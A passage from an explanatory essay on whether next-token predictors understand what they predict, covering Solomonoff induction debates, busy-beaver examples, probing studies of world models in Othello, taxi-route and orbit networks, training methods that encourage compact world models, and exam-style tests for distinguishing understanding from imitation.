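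Wei Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, an online discussion, saw no reason to assume that the universe is computable. Yudkowsky replied that the method does not assume this, because it is only meant to beat every computable way of assigning probabilities. If a person's reasoning is computable, the mixture includes it, even when the person is reasoning about uncomputable things. Dai agreed that such a person could not beat the mixture in a prediction game, but asked what would happen if someone used uncomputable physics to start "thinking uncomputable thoughts", a case the guarantee does not cover.

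Christopher King later defended Yudkowsky's answer on LessWrong. He suggested treating the programs in the mixture as methods of reasoning rather than descriptions of universes. The reasoning then has to be computable, even if the universe isn't. His simplest example has two orbs that both display the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. No program can compute all of these digits, and in the long run none can predict them better than a coin toss. But a short program can treat the first orb's digit as a coin toss and then predict that the second orb's digit will match. If this program is 200 bits long and the digits are binary, it loses 1,000 bits over 1,000 pairs, and the mixture loses at most 1,200, compared with 2,000 for a predictor that treats the orbs as unrelated.

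The same reasoning applies to the box. A program can treat the colour of the light as unpredictable and still predict that whenever the light is green, the explorers' computer will eventually stop. If that prediction keeps coming true, these programs gain weight, and the mixture comes to rely on the box much as the explorers do. It can use the oracle's answers even though none of its hypotheses describes the box as an oracle.

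In a 2010 discussion under the LessWrong post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, one commenter objected that the mixture must reach the same conclusion as a human, because it contains the computation the human carries out. Another replied that the mixture can compute what someone would say without believing it. It could correctly predict that an explorer will call the box an oracle and still treat the explorer as mistaken.

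This objection holds for a program that predicts the explorer's words. Such a program gains weight when she says what it predicted, whether or not it is true. But another program might use her reasoning to predict what the computer will do. That program gains weight only when the computer behaves as she expects, and as it does, the mixture's predictions about the computer come to match hers. Whether the mixture also shares her belief depends on what counts as a belief. In the comments on *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, one person prefers to say that Solomonoff induction has beliefs only about future observations. Another points out that it can favour programs that have beliefs about halting oracles.

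Adding oracles to the mixture would not remove the difficulty. Programs that could consult a halting oracle still could not decide which oracle-consulting programs stop, because that would require a stronger oracle. Dai's argument from Berry's paradox is more general. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so any precise rule for giving them probabilities must give some of them less than a given probability, even an absurdly small one. If that probability has a short name, the smallest of these numbers has a short description, "the smallest number to which the rule gives less than that probability". A rule that favoured everything with a short description would have to give this number a higher probability, which contradicts the description, so no precise rule can favour everything with a short description.

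One can object that a description shouldn't count if nobody can use it to compute the number. Dai answered that we can't rule out that physics would allow someone to build a device that finds the number. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, he asks whether the method might still be "good enough" for practical purposes, so that an AI approximating it would do as well as any other agent we might build, even without beliefs we would consider correct. This applies the claim that imitation can be as useful as understanding to an ideal predictor.

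### Waiting for the next 0

Dai's best example uses the busy-beaver numbers. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer with a tape and a fixed number of internal states. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states takes when started on a blank tape, not counting machines that never stop. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

These numbers eventually outgrow every function a program can compute. If a program could compute BB(n), or anything at least as large, it could solve the halting problem for machines with n states by running each one for that many steps. Any machine still running after that would never stop. According to a comment under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, researchers have found machines with only about six states that provably stop, but after a number of steps too large to write out in ordinary digits within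 the universe.

Consider a stream that consists of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, and so on, where BB(n) is the nth busy-beaver number. During each run of 1s, someone asks for the probability that another 0 will ever appear. A mathematician who has recognised the pattern keeps expecting one. The mixture's probability falls during the long runs, and gets arbitrarily close to zero as the runs get longer. So a human, who can't compute the busy-beaver numbers either, seems to have beaten the ideal predictor.

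A small calculation shows how this is compatible with the guarantee. Suppose the mixture contains only two programs, each with a weight of 1/2. One expects 1s for ever. The other is more patient, and after t 1s in a row it gives the next symbol a probability of 1/(t + 2) of being 0. Its probability of seeing nothing but 1s for t symbols is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

This shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the patient program assigns probability 1 to a 0 appearing eventually. But after 999,999 1s, its loss is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, while the program that predicts 1s for ever has lost nothing. The mixture now gives the patient program a weight of about one in a million, and gives the same probability to another 0 ever appearing. The mixture's loss is only about 1 bit, 19 bits less than the patient program's. If the next symbol is a 0, the other program's weight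 falls to zero, and the mixture's total loss is then exactly 1 bit more than the patient program's, as the guarantee allows.

The busy-beaver example does not contradict the bound, because the bound limits the total loss on symbols that have already appeared, while the question of whether another 0 will appear concerns the infinite future. A predictor can predict every finite stretch of the stream very well and still be almost certain of something false about what comes later.

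The mathematician avoids this mistake because she can consider a hypothesis she can't compute, that the runs are the busy-beaver numbers. If she initially gives it a probability of 10%, that probability never falls, because every symbol so far agrees with the hypothesis. But she can't use it to work out when the next 0 will come. Any method she can carry out to predict each symbol is already in the mixture, so the guarantee applies to it.

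The mixture also predicts this stream very well. Writing down the six machines that set the records for one to six states takes about 180 bits. A program that contains them and runs each in turn, counting the steps, reproduces the stream exactly up to the sixth 0. This program is in the mixture even if nobody knows which six-state machine sets the record. The mixture's total loss up to the sixth 0 is therefore at most about 180 bits plus the length of the code that runs the machines, even though the stream by then is longer than anyone could read.

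Dai also tried to show that the mistake could lead to worse predictions. He first proposed a stream chosen so that the mixture's preferred guess is always wrong. A program that always guesses 0 would then be right infinitely more often. Yudkowsky expected the mixture's probabilities on such a stream to get so close to 50% that its log loss would be only a finite amount worse than that of assigning 50% every time. He asked for an example in which the stream wasn't chosen to defeat the mixture.

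In Dai's next game, the runs have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 always pays 2^−100, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. The mathematician always bets on 1 because she knows the tiny payments will add up to more than 1 before the next 0 comes. The mixture gives too high a probability to a 0 at points that are easy to describe, such as when the current run is exactly twice as long as the previous one. If that probability is above 2^−100, an agent that relies on the mixture bets on 0 and gets nothing. This keeps happening in later runs, so the agent falls further and further behind, without limit. The losses grow very slowly, however, since a million such mistakes lose less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the payoff from one correct bet on 0.

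The game shows a gap in the usefulness claim, because a guarantee about log loss does not extend to the results of acting on the predictions. But the game produces an unlimited loss only by using payments of 2^−100 and numbers that no computer can calculate, so it gives little reason to distrust predictions such as weather forecasts.

### What the ideal implies for real learners

Sterkenburg doubts that the guarantee explains why training large predictors works so well, even if real systems are treated as approximations of the ideal one. Solomonoff induction is special because it eventually does well on every computable pattern, and by Putnam's argument no predictor that a computer can run does this. A computer can calculate better and better approximations to the ideal probabilities, but it can't tell how close it has come. At some point it has to stop and make a prediction, and any stopping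 rule that a program can follow produces another predictor with the same limitation.

Sterkenburg also argues that calling a system an approximation of Solomonoff induction tells us almost nothing about it. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the same predictor might take 1,000 bits in one language, a single bit in another and a million in a third. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can choose a language and a limit on computing time so that the approximation consists of that predictor alone. By this standard, even the table of 210 products and their prime factors approximates Solomonoff induction. He thinks it is more useful to ask what assumptions a learner makes about its data and where they hold.

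He has similar doubts about the method's preference for short programs, which people often present as a mathematical form of Occam's razor. The proof of the bound requires every rival to have a weight above zero, but it doesn't require shorter programs to have more weight. Favouring short programs makes the guarantee stronger for rivals that are simple in the chosen language and weaker for the rest. This helps if the world is simple in that language, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it is.

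Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train networks directly towards the ideal predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. Because the outputs come from randomly chosen programs, a perfectly trained network with enough capacity would give each possible next symbol the same probability as a mixture of those programs does.

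Nobody can calculate the ideal loss on this data, so the networks were compared with an upper limit on it, based on a shortened version of the program that produced each output. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, although they never saw the programs, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. This doesn't show that they came close to the ideal loss, because the limit is loose. Many other programs would produce the same output, and the ideal mixture would get credit for all of them.

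A separate test allows a clearer comparison because it used data for which a known method computes the best possible mixture. The probability of each symbol in this data depended on a varying number of the symbols just before it. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicted as well as the best mixture. So did the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. However, the sources in this test were a much narrower class than all programs.

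The transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better than random guessing on a separate set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models' ability to pick up a new task from a few examples may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They also say they cannot guarantee that their own networks have its universality.

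The LSTM and the transformer had both matched the best method, but only the LSTM continued to predict well on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as any in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues think the main reason is that the transformer's way of tracking each symbol's position does not carry over well to positions beyond those in training.

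## Whether trained predictors contain a model of what they predict

Two networks can have the same scores, as Grau-Moya and colleagues' LSTM and transformer did at first, and still work differently. One way to find out how a network predicts is to examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of a transformer computes for every token. If training on prediction produces functional understanding, the activations should contain some description of whatever produced the data, and the network should use it. Researchers call such a description a world model, and they have found evidence both that trained predictors contain world models and that they don't.

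### What would count as a world model

The 2025 note that denied a model of the game to a tic-tac-toe table also gives a definition that experimenters can test. In it, Li and colleagues start with a world in some state w. Observation turns w into data, and from the data the network computes activations z. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

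g(z) = φ(w)

Here φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as the number in a register, and g reads that description from the network's activations. In practice g is a probe, a small program that researchers train for this task. The most common kind is linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the description itself. For example, if the activations merely copied the text of a register program, a powerful enough probe could run the program to get the number.

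Further conditions rule out trivial cases. In one exercise, a register holds 3 and a program adds 4, then doubles the result. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it from the input. If the text reported the register's contents after every step, a probe that found them in the activations would have found little more than a copy. The model counts as emergent only if no equally simple function could read it from the output. The network has to output 14, so finding 14 inside it is less interesting than finding the 7 that the register holds before the doubling. Finally, the model is causal if changing it changes the output to match. Replacing the 7 with a 6 should make the network predict 12.

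Researchers can easily mistake a property of the data for something the network has learned. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. A probe that finds the positions of cities in a language model might therefore be reading something that was already in the data. The same problem arises when a network receives successive measurements of a system as input. If the system is described by n quantities, 2n + 1 successive measurements of one of them are usually enough to reconstruct its whole state.

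OpenAI's network for predicting Amazon reviews has a causal model of at least one thing, the reviewer's mood. When researchers fixed the unit that tracks this mood at one value, the network generated unfavourable reviews, and when they fixed it at another, it generated favourable ones. The unit doesn't determine which character comes next, so a causal model can still leave most of the output unexplained.

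This definition is fairly undemanding. The network only has to represent the current state, not the effects of possible actions, and the model may work for some subjects and not others. Li and colleagues suspect these local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

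Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million such lists, in which every move was legal but random. They did not give the network the board, the rules, or any information about which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opened on one particular square, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

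They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. A slightly more powerful probe, with one extra layer of units, was wrong on only 1.7%. On the random network it was wrong on about 26%, so the probe was not computing the board state by itself.

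To test whether the network used this board, the researchers chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. If the network relies on its internal board, it should then predict moves that are legal on the altered one, and its predictions did change in this way. The network therefore seems to use a board that it learned, and that neither the list of moves nor the predicted move contains in any simple form.

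The linear probes did poorly because the researchers had labelled discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can read the board if discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose one activation is 1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move, and another is 1 when that player is White. The disc is black when exactly one of these activations is 1. No single weighted sum can detect that, for the same reason that no single unit could compute the function in the discussion of Guest and colleagues.

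Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar results in seven language models they trained on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99% accuracy on an unsupervised test of whether they had learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar across models.

Li and colleagues report in their 2025 note that later investigations found that the original network uses a variety of brittle rules of thumb, as well as its model of the board, to predict moves. They take this as a sign that the world model explains only part of what the network does.

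### Rules of action and hidden causes

Planning requires knowing what actions do, which the Othello probes did not test. Researchers in AI planning often describe actions in a notation called STRIPS. It represents the state of the world as a list of true facts, and each action as the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it adds, and the facts it removes. For example, to stack block A on block B, a gripper must be holding A, and B must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards, A is on B, the gripper is empty, and B is no longer clear.

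Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on 100,000 sequences of actions in each of five small worlds, such as stacking blocks, moving cars by ferry and crossing a maze. After each step, the network predicted whether a given action was possible. They also added test actions, each possible only if a particular fact was true. They used the trained network's predictions for these actions to infer the state of the world at any point, and then to work out the world's rules. For example, a fact counted as a requirement for an action if it was true at least 95% of the times that action occurred.

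They gave these rules to an ordinary planning program and tested it on the larger versions of the worlds, with starting points and goals that had not appeared in training. Its plans were correct every time in four worlds and 98% of the time in the maze.

The rules extracted from two standard transformers were correct, but the transformers themselves were unreliable on sequences longer than those they had trained on. In the world of blocks, they classified every action correctly in more than 99% of the training sequences, which had at most 50 actions, but in only 24% and 36% of sequences with up to 200 actions. A transformer whose attention concentrated on the most recent relevant action got 99.8% right, presumably because whether a block is clear depends on the last action that affected it.

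This is weaker evidence about ordinary next-token prediction than it may appear. The training data included impossible actions labeled as impossible, which ordinary text rarely provides. The test actions also required the networks to output whether individual facts were true, so the state was part of the required output and does not count as emergent. Counting over many sequences removes occasional mistakes, so the extracted rules may be more accurate than what the networks learned.

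Many sources also have a hidden state that the data reveal only partly. To predict such a source as well as possible, a system needs a probability for each possible hidden state and has to update these probabilities after every token, much as Solomonoff's mixture updates the weights of its programs. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calculates these probabilities for some artificial sources and finds them in the activations of trained transformers, where a linear probe could read them, though sometimes only by combining several layers. For some sources, the possible combinations of probabilities form a fractal, and the activations had the same shape. It is hard to see how a list of word associations would produce this shape.

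Shai and colleagues also found that their transformers' activations contained information about the future beyond the next token, including distinctions that affect only later tokens. For example, suppose a source prints A or B, then a dash, then the first letter again. The first letter is always followed by a dash, so a system could predict the dash without keeping track of which letter came before it. It would need that information only to predict the final letter.

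### A map with impossible streets

A city is a harder test than a board game because it has thousands of places and no simple rule for how they connect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) made training sequences from taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each sequence gave the starting point and the destination, followed by compass directions such as north or east. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after randomly varying the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

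All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns. They produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of places not seen in training, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe correctly read the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. By the standards of the first Othello tests, the networks seemed to have learned the map.

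The researchers then checked whether the networks treated places consistently. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow exactly the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 on this test. Routes that reach different places should allow different continuations. The first two networks detected only 20% and 24% of these differences, while the third, trained on random routes, detected practically all of them.

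The map the researchers reconstructed from that last network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether the network had a good map and had only made a few slips in writing out directions, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

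These flaws matter when a driver has to take a detour. The researchers replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones and counted how often the networks still completed a valid route. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. For the network trained on random walks, the share was still 97% when they replaced half the turns.

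They found a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games passed the consistency tests and played almost perfectly after detours. Another network, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, failed immediately. It had far fewer games to learn from, about 140,000, which may explain some of the difference. But expert records have another disadvantage. Champions and drivers on the shortest route seldom end up in strange places, so their records contain little about how to continue from there.

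Vafa and colleagues explain why the next-turn test missed all this by describing a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs until the board is full, even after someone gets four in a row, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Full columns are rare, so a program that ignores the board and chooses a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards. It would score almost perfectly on the test.

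But they also prove that if a predictor is exactly right about which tokens can follow each legal sequence, it must accept exactly the sequences that the rules allow. So in these worlds perfect prediction guarantees the right map, at least as far as behaviour goes. Nearly perfect prediction doesn't guarantee this, because the few errors may occur exactly where the state matters.

### Good orbits and bad forces

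Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets with geometric rules, but Isaac Newton found the law of force behind them, which applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

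They then gave the network some further training to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces as examples, and the network's estimates of the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its estimates. In five different samples the program found five different formulas, none of them like Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

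This test was harder than it looks in one respect, because the network had to estimate a force that depends on a planet's mass, and the planet's positions reveal almost nothing about that mass. The sun's pull on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, and acceleration is force divided by mass, so the mass cancels out and a heavy planet follows practically the same orbit as a light one. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another. The comparison learner, by contrast, was given the mass. But the missing mass does not explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the network could have learned from the examples how strongly the sun pulls each planet. Nor does it explain any errors in the force's direction, which is towards the sun whatever the planet's mass.

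The researchers call their method an inductive-bias probe. It tests how a network extends a few examples of a new task, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations. In one example, a walker moves left or right, or stays still, on a line of five positions. Networks trained on records of such walks always predict a legal move. The researchers then assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random, label a few walks according to where they end, train the network on these, and have it label other walks. If the network organises walks by position, it should give the same label to any two that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 and the LSTM 0.78, while an untrained transformer scored 0.27.

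In Othello, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71, so learning to predict legal moves had not made the transformer any more likely to treat two games alike when they led to the same board. The networks tended to group together boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the result was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. The researchers conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to determine which moves can come next.

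### Fitting the data without the rule

Prediction can also fail on data just like the training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used a puzzle in which several chains of numbered points start from one central point. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the end of one chain, and the answer is the path from the centre to that end. The path is easy to find by working backwards, because each point has only one predecessor. Someone who works forwards has to choose the right chain at the first step, and can then follow the links.

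In ordinary training, a network predicts each token of the answer after seeing all the correct tokens before it. Once it has seen the first point of the right chain, it can find the next one by looking up a single link, without considering the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. They trained networks of two designs on 200,000 puzzles until the networks fitted the training answers perfectly. On new puzzles, the networks chose the right chain no more often than chance, which is one time in five when there are five chains. When the researchers supplied a wrong first point, the networks nearly always followed that chain to its end. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that the networks failed even with two chains of five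 points.

This result weakens one defence of the compression argument, that a large error on a hard token will push training towards the computation needed to predict it. With five chains, guessing the first point gives a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on every puzzle, yet the networks never learned to work backwards. Working backwards takes several steps, and getting only some of them right is no better than guessing, so training can't approach the solution gradually. The networks could reduce their loss on the training puzzles only by memorising the first point of each.

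The task became easy when the researchers reversed the answers, so that the networks wrote the path from the end to the centre. As with the list of primes, the difficulty came from the order of the tokens. Hiding the earlier points of the answer during training worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the networks then couldn't fit even the training data. The researchers conjecture that stories pose a similar problem because an author has to plan later events before writing earlier ones, but did not test this.

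Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, also found that hiding information during training can help. One of their artificial worlds has 1,024 states and two actions, left and right, which undo each other. If going left leads from state 2 to state 1, then going right must lead from 1 to 2. They withheld 5% of the transitions from training, all of which could be inferred from the others using this rule. Under ordinary training, a network received each path as alternating states and actions and predicted each new state. It learned every transition it saw and practically none of those withheld. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training did not help.

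They then hid the middle state. The network received the starting state and two actions, and had to predict where the actions led. The paths were the same as before, but the network now got at least 93% of the withheld transitions right. The average across several types of network and three kinds of rule was 96%.

A table with one entry for each state and action, 2,048 in all, can solve the ordinary version of this task. It reaches the minimum loss, like the 210-line table of products, and contains no rule about left and right. When the middle state is hidden, the network has to combine two actions internally. This evidently makes training more likely to produce a representation consistent with the rule, although a table applied twice would still fit the data.

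The same change helped with language. Detkov and Thomson took base models with between 270 million and 4 billion adjustable settings and trained them further on facts about people with made-up names. Some sentences named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". When the sentences named the middle person, the models correctly inferred only about 1% of the withheld facts. When the sentences left her out, the models inferred 73% of the withheld facts about grandparents and 45% of those that reversed a relation such as predecessor and successor. Neither kind of sentence taught the models to infer that Dana is Ines's child from the fact that Ines is Dana's parent. This is probably because a parent can have several children. In an artificial family tree, a 10% chance of a second child lowered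 accuracy from 99% to 63%.

The method has other limits. No network learned that repeating an action three, four or five times led back to the start. The networks were also much less accurate on facts that followed from other withheld facts. In a world where the order of two actions made no difference, accuracy was 95% for facts that followed directly, 49% for those that needed a second round of inference, and 15% for those that needed a third. Training on paths of four actions instead of two raised accuracy on the second-round facts to 95%.

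### How the results fit together

The experiments seem to conflict mainly because predicting the next step seldom requires the whole state. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and at most points in the long game of Connect Four every column is open. A network can therefore predict nearly perfectly from part of the state, and a test of legal moves will not show which part is missing. Li and colleagues' edits showed that the network used its internal board to choose moves, which is compatible with the finding that it did not use the same board to organise a new task.

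A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. A layer contains hundreds of activations, and with enough labelled examples a probe can be trained to use any combination of them that reveals the state. The 2025 note by Li and colleagues describes a network in which one group of activations contains a world model while the rest of the network uses only another group. The Manhattan networks seem to be a less extreme case. The probe could usually read the current intersection, but the networks still treated two routes to it differently, so their predictions must also have depended on the route taken. In Othello, the edits show that the encoded board influenced the predicted moves, but not that it was the only influence.

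The design of a transformer makes this kind of inconsistency likely. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens whenever it makes a prediction, so it doesn't have to keep a complete, up-to-date record of the state, whereas an LSTM has to carry everything it will need in a memory of fixed size. A transformer treats two routes to the same intersection as different lists of turns unless it learns in training to treat them alike.

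The training data also matter. Othello records never show the board, and taxi directions don't name the intersections along the way, so a network has to combine many steps internally, as in Detkov and Thomson's better method. Random games and random wanderings also exposed the networks to a much wider range of states than expert play or shortest routes would. That may be why the same kind of network could learn a fairly complete Othello board and a poor map of Manhattan.

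The experiments also used different standards. Shai and colleagues tested whether the activations contained certain probabilities, while the study of orbits tested whether a network could use what it had learned to answer a new question from a few examples. A good tennis player can tell where a ball will land without being able to calculate the forces on it. Whether that inability counts as a failure to understand depends on how far functional understanding should extend to new situations.

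### Changing what the network has to predict

If ordinary training does not lead a transformer to keep a compact record of the state, developers can change the training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) keep the usual loss and add a second task. A small extra network receives the transformer's final activations for one token, along with the next token, and predicts the transformer's final activations for that next token. The transformer learns to produce activations that make this prediction possible. The extra network is not needed after training.

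The researchers prove that if both tasks succeed perfectly, the activations at each point contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The current activations give the probabilities for the next token. Once a token is chosen, the extra network gives the next activations. Repeating these two steps generates the rest of the sequence without using the earlier tokens again. Ordinary training achieves only the first step. However, activations that recorded the entire route would also satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same place will produce the same activations.

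*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested a different change, in which the network predicts several future tokens at each step. It used the same Manhattan routes as the 2024 study, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared. In the table, consistency is a score from 0 to 1 for treating two routes to the same place alike.

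| Routes and share of turns replaced | Training | Consistency | Valid routes after detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 75% | Next token, one pass (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.50 | 74% |
| Random, 75% | Next token, six passes (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.65 | 85% |
| Random, 75% | Next token and next activations, six passes (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.71 | 95% |
| Shortest, 1% | Next token (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 69% |
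| Shortest, 1% | Next token, 30 passes (Zhong and colleagues) | 0.11 | 69% |
| Shortest, 1% | Next eight tokens, 30 passes (Zhong and colleagues) | 0.11 | 72% |
| Shortest, 1% | Next eight tokens with a correction, 30 passes (Zhong and colleagues) | 0.14 | 73% |

On the random routes, longer training with the ordinary method accounts for about half of the improvement in handling detours, so the original failure was probably due in part to too little training. On the shortest routes, the ordinary network performed almost exactly the same after 30 passes through the data as the 2024 network had, and the new methods helped only a little. The choice of routes mattered much more than the choice of what to predict. Experts mostly take the best route, so a world model may be hard to learn from records of what they do.

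Training a network to predict several tokens ahead can also teach it false connections. Suppose the training paths go from A through C to E, and from B through D to E. Training the network to predict E from A, two steps ahead, can also strengthen the connection from A to D, because D leads to E, even though there is no road from A to D. In a simulated street network, Zhong and colleagues' model gave an illegal shortcut of this kind a probability of about 2 in 100,000 with ordinary training and 13 in 100,000 when it predicted four tokens. Their correction, which compares each long-range prediction with the activations the network later computes on the true path, reduced the probability to 8 in 100,000. They tested these methods only on navigation, not on ordinary language.

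Teoh and colleagues' networks also found the right path in the chain puzzle nearly every time, even with seven chains. In an arithmetic game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, their method raised accuracy from 33% to 59%. Predicting eight extra tokens gave 57%.

All these methods still train a network to predict, so the failures don't show that prediction is the wrong task for producing a world model. Teoh and colleagues add the network's own activations to what it has to predict, Zhong and colleagues add later tokens, and Detkov and Thomson have it predict the same states from less information. The failures show that a network can predict the next token very well without a world model, and that it may then have little more to gain from acquiring one.

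The benefits have so far been much smaller for general language models. Teoh and colleagues trained networks with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Their best version averaged 59.2% on a set of multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, but its log loss on web text was about 0.05 bits per token worse. They suggest that larger models might benefit more.

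## Which tests could tell understanding from imitation

Researchers can probe a network only if they have access to its activations, and for the strongest language models, only the companies that built them do. Everyone else has to judge these models by what they write. A right answer is weak evidence of understanding if a system without understanding would often give it too, so a good test needs questions that an imitator would probably get wrong.

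### What exams take for granted

A teacher can test whether a student understands leap years by asking about just two years, 1900 and 2000. Every fourth year is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 is one only if it is also divisible by 400. People who get this wrong usually either forget the whole exception and get 1900 wrong, or remember only that it excludes years divisible by 100 and get 2000 wrong.

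| How the candidate decides | 1900 | 2000 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | No | Yes | No |
| Every fourth year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every fourth year, except those divisible by 100 | No | No | No |
| Remembers 1900 and 2000, otherwise every fourth year | No | Yes | Yes |

The last candidate passes the exam but is wrong about 2300. Hardly any human would do both, so the teacher has no reason to ask about that year. A program might well do both, because writing about calendars often mentions 1900 and 2000 but seldom 2300.

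Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the teacher's assumption precisely. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives a yes or no for every possible case, and write f* for the correct one. A set of questions S, as small as possible, is a "keystone" if the following holds for every interpretation f that people actually have:

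if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Correct answers about the years 1900 and 2000 are enough to show understanding if only the first three candidates are possible, but not if the fourth is possible too. An exam for people is therefore a sound test of a language model only if it also catches the misunderstandings the model might have.

Texas A&M (2026) makes a similar point about Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, noting that exams for humans suit "a very different kind of learner". The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) adds that developers now aim at such benchmarks, so rising scores mean models have become better at that kind of question. The training text may also contain the questions or close variants of them, in which case a model can answer as the fourth candidate does.

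Another weakness of essays and Turing tests is that their results depend partly on who judges them. People read meaning into fluent text, as the islander did with the octopus's reply about the catapult. Judges also disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a computing education study in which 28 graders used the same rubric. Their agreement was close to zero, and they were inconsistent even when regrading the same work. In a British medical examination, differences in how strict the examiners were changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. A Turing test also penalises some abilities, since a machine that instantly multiplies two seven-digit numbers reveals that it isn't human.

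### Changing a familiar task

An examiner can take a task that a model does well and change it so that the usual answer becomes wrong. The question about the sorting program that compared items two places apart was a test of this kind.

*LUDIUS* (2026) tests how well language models handle everyday social situations between robots and people. In one edition, the model receives a set of norms to follow. A model might ignore them and still pass because it has absorbed ordinary politeness from its training text. To check for this, the researchers reversed the norms. For example, if the original norm were to knock before entering a bedroom, the reversed one would be to walk straight in, and a model that relied on ordinary politeness would keep knocking. Models passed an episode under the original norms in 57 cases, and in 56 of those they also passed under the reversed norms. If politeness alone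 had been enough to pass half of the reversed episodes, we would expect 28 or 29.

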